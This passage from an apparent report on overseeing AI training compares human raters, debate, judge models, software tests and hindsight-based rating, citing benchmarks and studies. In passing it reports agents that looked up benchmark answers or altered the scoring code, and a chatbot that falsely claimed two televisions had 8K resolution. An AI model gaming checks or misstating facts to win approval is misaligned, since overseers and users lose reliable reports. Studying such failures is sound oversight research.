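That warning looks justified. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) asked crowdworkers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The raters' majority answer was right for 80.6% of the 1,918 sentences, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right for 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least certain, the majority answer was right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

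The researchers then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, search results and quoted evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the fact-checker's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, these raters did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but raters then did significantly worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. With evidence alone and a majority vote on the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

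This benefit disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made raters less accurate.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on a wider range of tasks, including recognising lies by AI models and dangerous plans by agents. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale. In a third condition, Gemini split the question into parts and suggested answers to the parts it was confident about. The table shows how often the majority of three raters was right:

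| Questions | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's partial answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| The model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| All | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, so gains and losses nearly cancelled:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

The loss matters more for training than this average suggests, because people are most useful where they correct a model's mistakes, and they did so much less often with help. Showing them alternatives did little to prevent this. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison was observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the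 difference.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually a person or a weaker model, decides between them. A rater who sees one confident verdict has no reason to look for the opposing case, but a debate presents both. In Jain and colleagues' study, showing two opposing verdicts avoided the harm that a single wrong verdict caused.

Most of the evidence that debate improves accuracy comes from an artificial setting. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. In those experiments, debate could help people judge the answers more accurately, and judges tended to be more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Jain and colleagues conclude from the published experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the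 judge doesn't.

In their own test, raters saw two outputs from the fact-checker, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters did no better than raters working alone, whether the fact-checker's usual verdict was right or wrong, and significantly worse than raters who saw only evidence. The debate had a single round, so neither side could answer the other, and the raters may have ignored it.

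The formula for critiques helps explain these results. In a debate both answers always receive an objection, so c and h are both 1, and the fact that somebody has objected tells the judge nothing. Accuracy then depends on how often the judge believes a valid objection, a, and an invalid one, b:

P(correct) = ½ + ½ × (a − b)

If the judge believes 90% of valid objections and 30% of invalid ones, accuracy is 80%. If the judge believes both kinds equally often, accuracy is 50%. A debater who can quote a story that the judge hasn't read can settle many disputes, so the judge believes most valid objections and few invalid ones. Jain and colleagues' raters could already search the web, so the debaters had less to add. A debate about whether a change to a large program is safe could be even harder to judge, because the judge may not understand the evidence that would settle it.

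### Judge models that read whole trajectories

Developers can also replace the rater with a judge model, which can read all 200 steps of a run without losing concentration. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models on long computer tasks. People wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one requirement and recorded themselves carrying out both. Matching each recording with the other instruction produces a failure that looks like finished work. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it as requested over 115 steps.

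The benchmark contains 523 correct runs and 850 swapped ones, with a median of 121 steps. When the researchers withheld the instructions from one judge, it called 98.9% of both kinds successful, so the judge has to compare the run with the exact request. The table shows some results on the 528 hardest items. A judge with tools decides which screenshots to open, while a direct judge receives the whole run at once, with smaller images:

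| Judge | Correct runs accepted | Failed runs rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

GPT-5.5 with tools had the best average, and guessing would give 50%. Tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen.

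Two judges with similar averages can produce very different training data. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs and developers train it on the runs that a judge accepts. Failures would make up 36% of the accepted runs if the judge were GPT-5.5 with tools, and 62% if it were the direct Qwen judge, whose average is three points lower. These rates apply to failures as subtle as the swapped runs, but real agents also fail in more obvious ways.

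*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for obvious failures. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the same verdict as people on 89% of 128 runs by a phone agent. In AgentHorizon, the same model with tools averaged 91% on the easier items but only 69% on the hardest. The phone runs had at most 50 steps, and when agents could read the phone's interface as text, about half of the leading models' failures came from running out of steps. Running out of steps is much easier to see than a pentagon in place of a triangle. When the iOSWorld judge assessed each screenshot separately, it wrongly marked 188 requirements as met, compared with 79 when it read the whole run.

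AI judges are particularly weak at spotting side effects, as were the people who labelled long runs. GPT-5.5 with tools identified 24% of the harmful side effects in AgentHorizon, and no other judge with tools identified more than about 12%. These figures count only cases where the judge named the type of failure correctly, so judges may have rejected more of these runs for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted one run in which the person completed the requested work and also posted to a channel for the whole organisation.

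AgentHorizon suggests that judges share mistakes with each other. Lù and colleagues chose the hardest items by how often three other models misjudged them, and every judge they tested did worse on those items. If the judges' errors were independent, this selection would not have lowered their scores, though ambiguous instructions or wrong labels could explain part of the drop. AgentHorizon can't show whether judges also share the mistakes of the agents they grade, because people recorded the runs.

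Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people add information that a second model doesn't. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for the errors of people and a model. Someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would be right 74.9% of the time with the two models, and at least 78.1% of the time with people and one model. But this information is difficult to use. The researchers' methods for choosing between the human and AI answers scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

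If a policy and its judge share a blind spot, training will reinforce it, as it does other systematic errors. Lù and colleagues also cite research in which judges favoured models related to themselves.

### Passing the tests

Software tests can settle some questions, such as whether a program gives the right output, without relying on anyone's opinion. But a program can pass its tests and still not be useful.

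In August 2025, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared test results with human review. In its *Research Update*, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The original developers had written tests for each task, which the agent could not see. The agent's code passed all of a task's tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but the researchers judged that the projects could not have used any of the 15 without changes.

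All four attempts that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests missed. The reviewers estimated that each would take about 26 minutes to fix, a third of the time people had spent on an average task.

The sample is small, both projects have high standards, and the reviewers were not the original developers. Models have also improved considerably since early 2025. But the gap has not disappeared. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study in which project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-Bench, a standard coding benchmark.

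Tests can also give the wrong result. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found benchmark answers online or changed the code that scored them. A scoring bug also understated one model's ability by 16%. They recommend reading the agent's logs as well as its score, because an agent that fails through a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting part of a project.

It would be sensible to use tests for whatever they can check and have raters compare only the solutions that pass. Raters would then judge readability and documentation, which they can see, without having to guess whether the code works. Some tasks don't allow this. Lù and colleagues point out that automatic checks are hard to write for tasks with many valid outcomes, such as designing a logo.

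### Judging after the consequences are known

A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. In *RLHS*, researchers from Princeton University delayed the judgement until after the outcome. In their main example, a chatbot advises a shopper, who chooses one of three products or none. The shopper may need a television with 8K resolution, for example, but has to ask about the products' features because only the chatbot can see them all.

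The team trained chatbots on comparisons between pairs of conversations, with an AI model playing both the shopper and the rater. In ordinary training, the rater picked the better conversation straight away. In the hindsight version, the rater first saw the simulated outcome, such as whether the chosen television had 8K resolution.

The researchers scored the real benefit to the shopper. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $400 when $300 would have been enough scores 0.75. During training with immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while the benefit fell below zero. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

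The team then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots before they knew the outcome, so a comparison at that point would have missed nearly all of the difference.

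Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to lie. It uses the product's actual features rather than the chatbot's claims about them, so a false claim can't improve the simulated outcome. But an inaccurate simulation can still reward bad advice. Shopping suits the method because product features, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, are matters of plain fact. Predicting what a software change will do to a company over a year is much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that long, multi-stage tasks will need more elaborate simulations.

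Real outcomes avoid this problem, but they take time to arrive and depend partly on luck, and bad outcomes harm real users. Some damage also goes unreported, because users may never learn that an agent deleted a file.

### What each kind of help costs

| Help | Main cost | Errors it can remove | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written critiques | Rater's time to check each claim | Overlooked faults | Invented faults and undue trust in the critic |
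| Debate | Reading two arguments | Undue trust in one verdict | Decisions based on persuasiveness |
| Judge model | About $0.40 per run for GPT-5.5 with tools | Steps that nobody read | Mistakes shared with other models |
| Tests | Writing checks for each task | False claims of success | Neglect of anything the tests leave out |
| Later outcomes | A simulation, or waiting | Misleading promises | Simulation errors and luck |

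Judge models most clearly save human time. Human reviewers in AgentHorizon took 1.7 hours per recording for the first review alone. Critiques and debates save less time because a person still has to decide. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in raters' time did not consistently improve accuracy. Tests take a lot of work to write but are easy to rerun, so they suit training that repeats the same tasks many times.

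Combining two checks helps only if they miss different failures. Suppose tests miss 20% of failed runs and a judge model misses 10%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of failures get past both. If every failure that the judge misses also passes the tests, 10% get past both, and the tests add nothing. Developers can measure this overlap by planting known faults, as McAleese and colleagues did, and counting how many both checks miss. The planted faults have to resemble the agent's real ones, which is difficult when nobody has noticed those yet.
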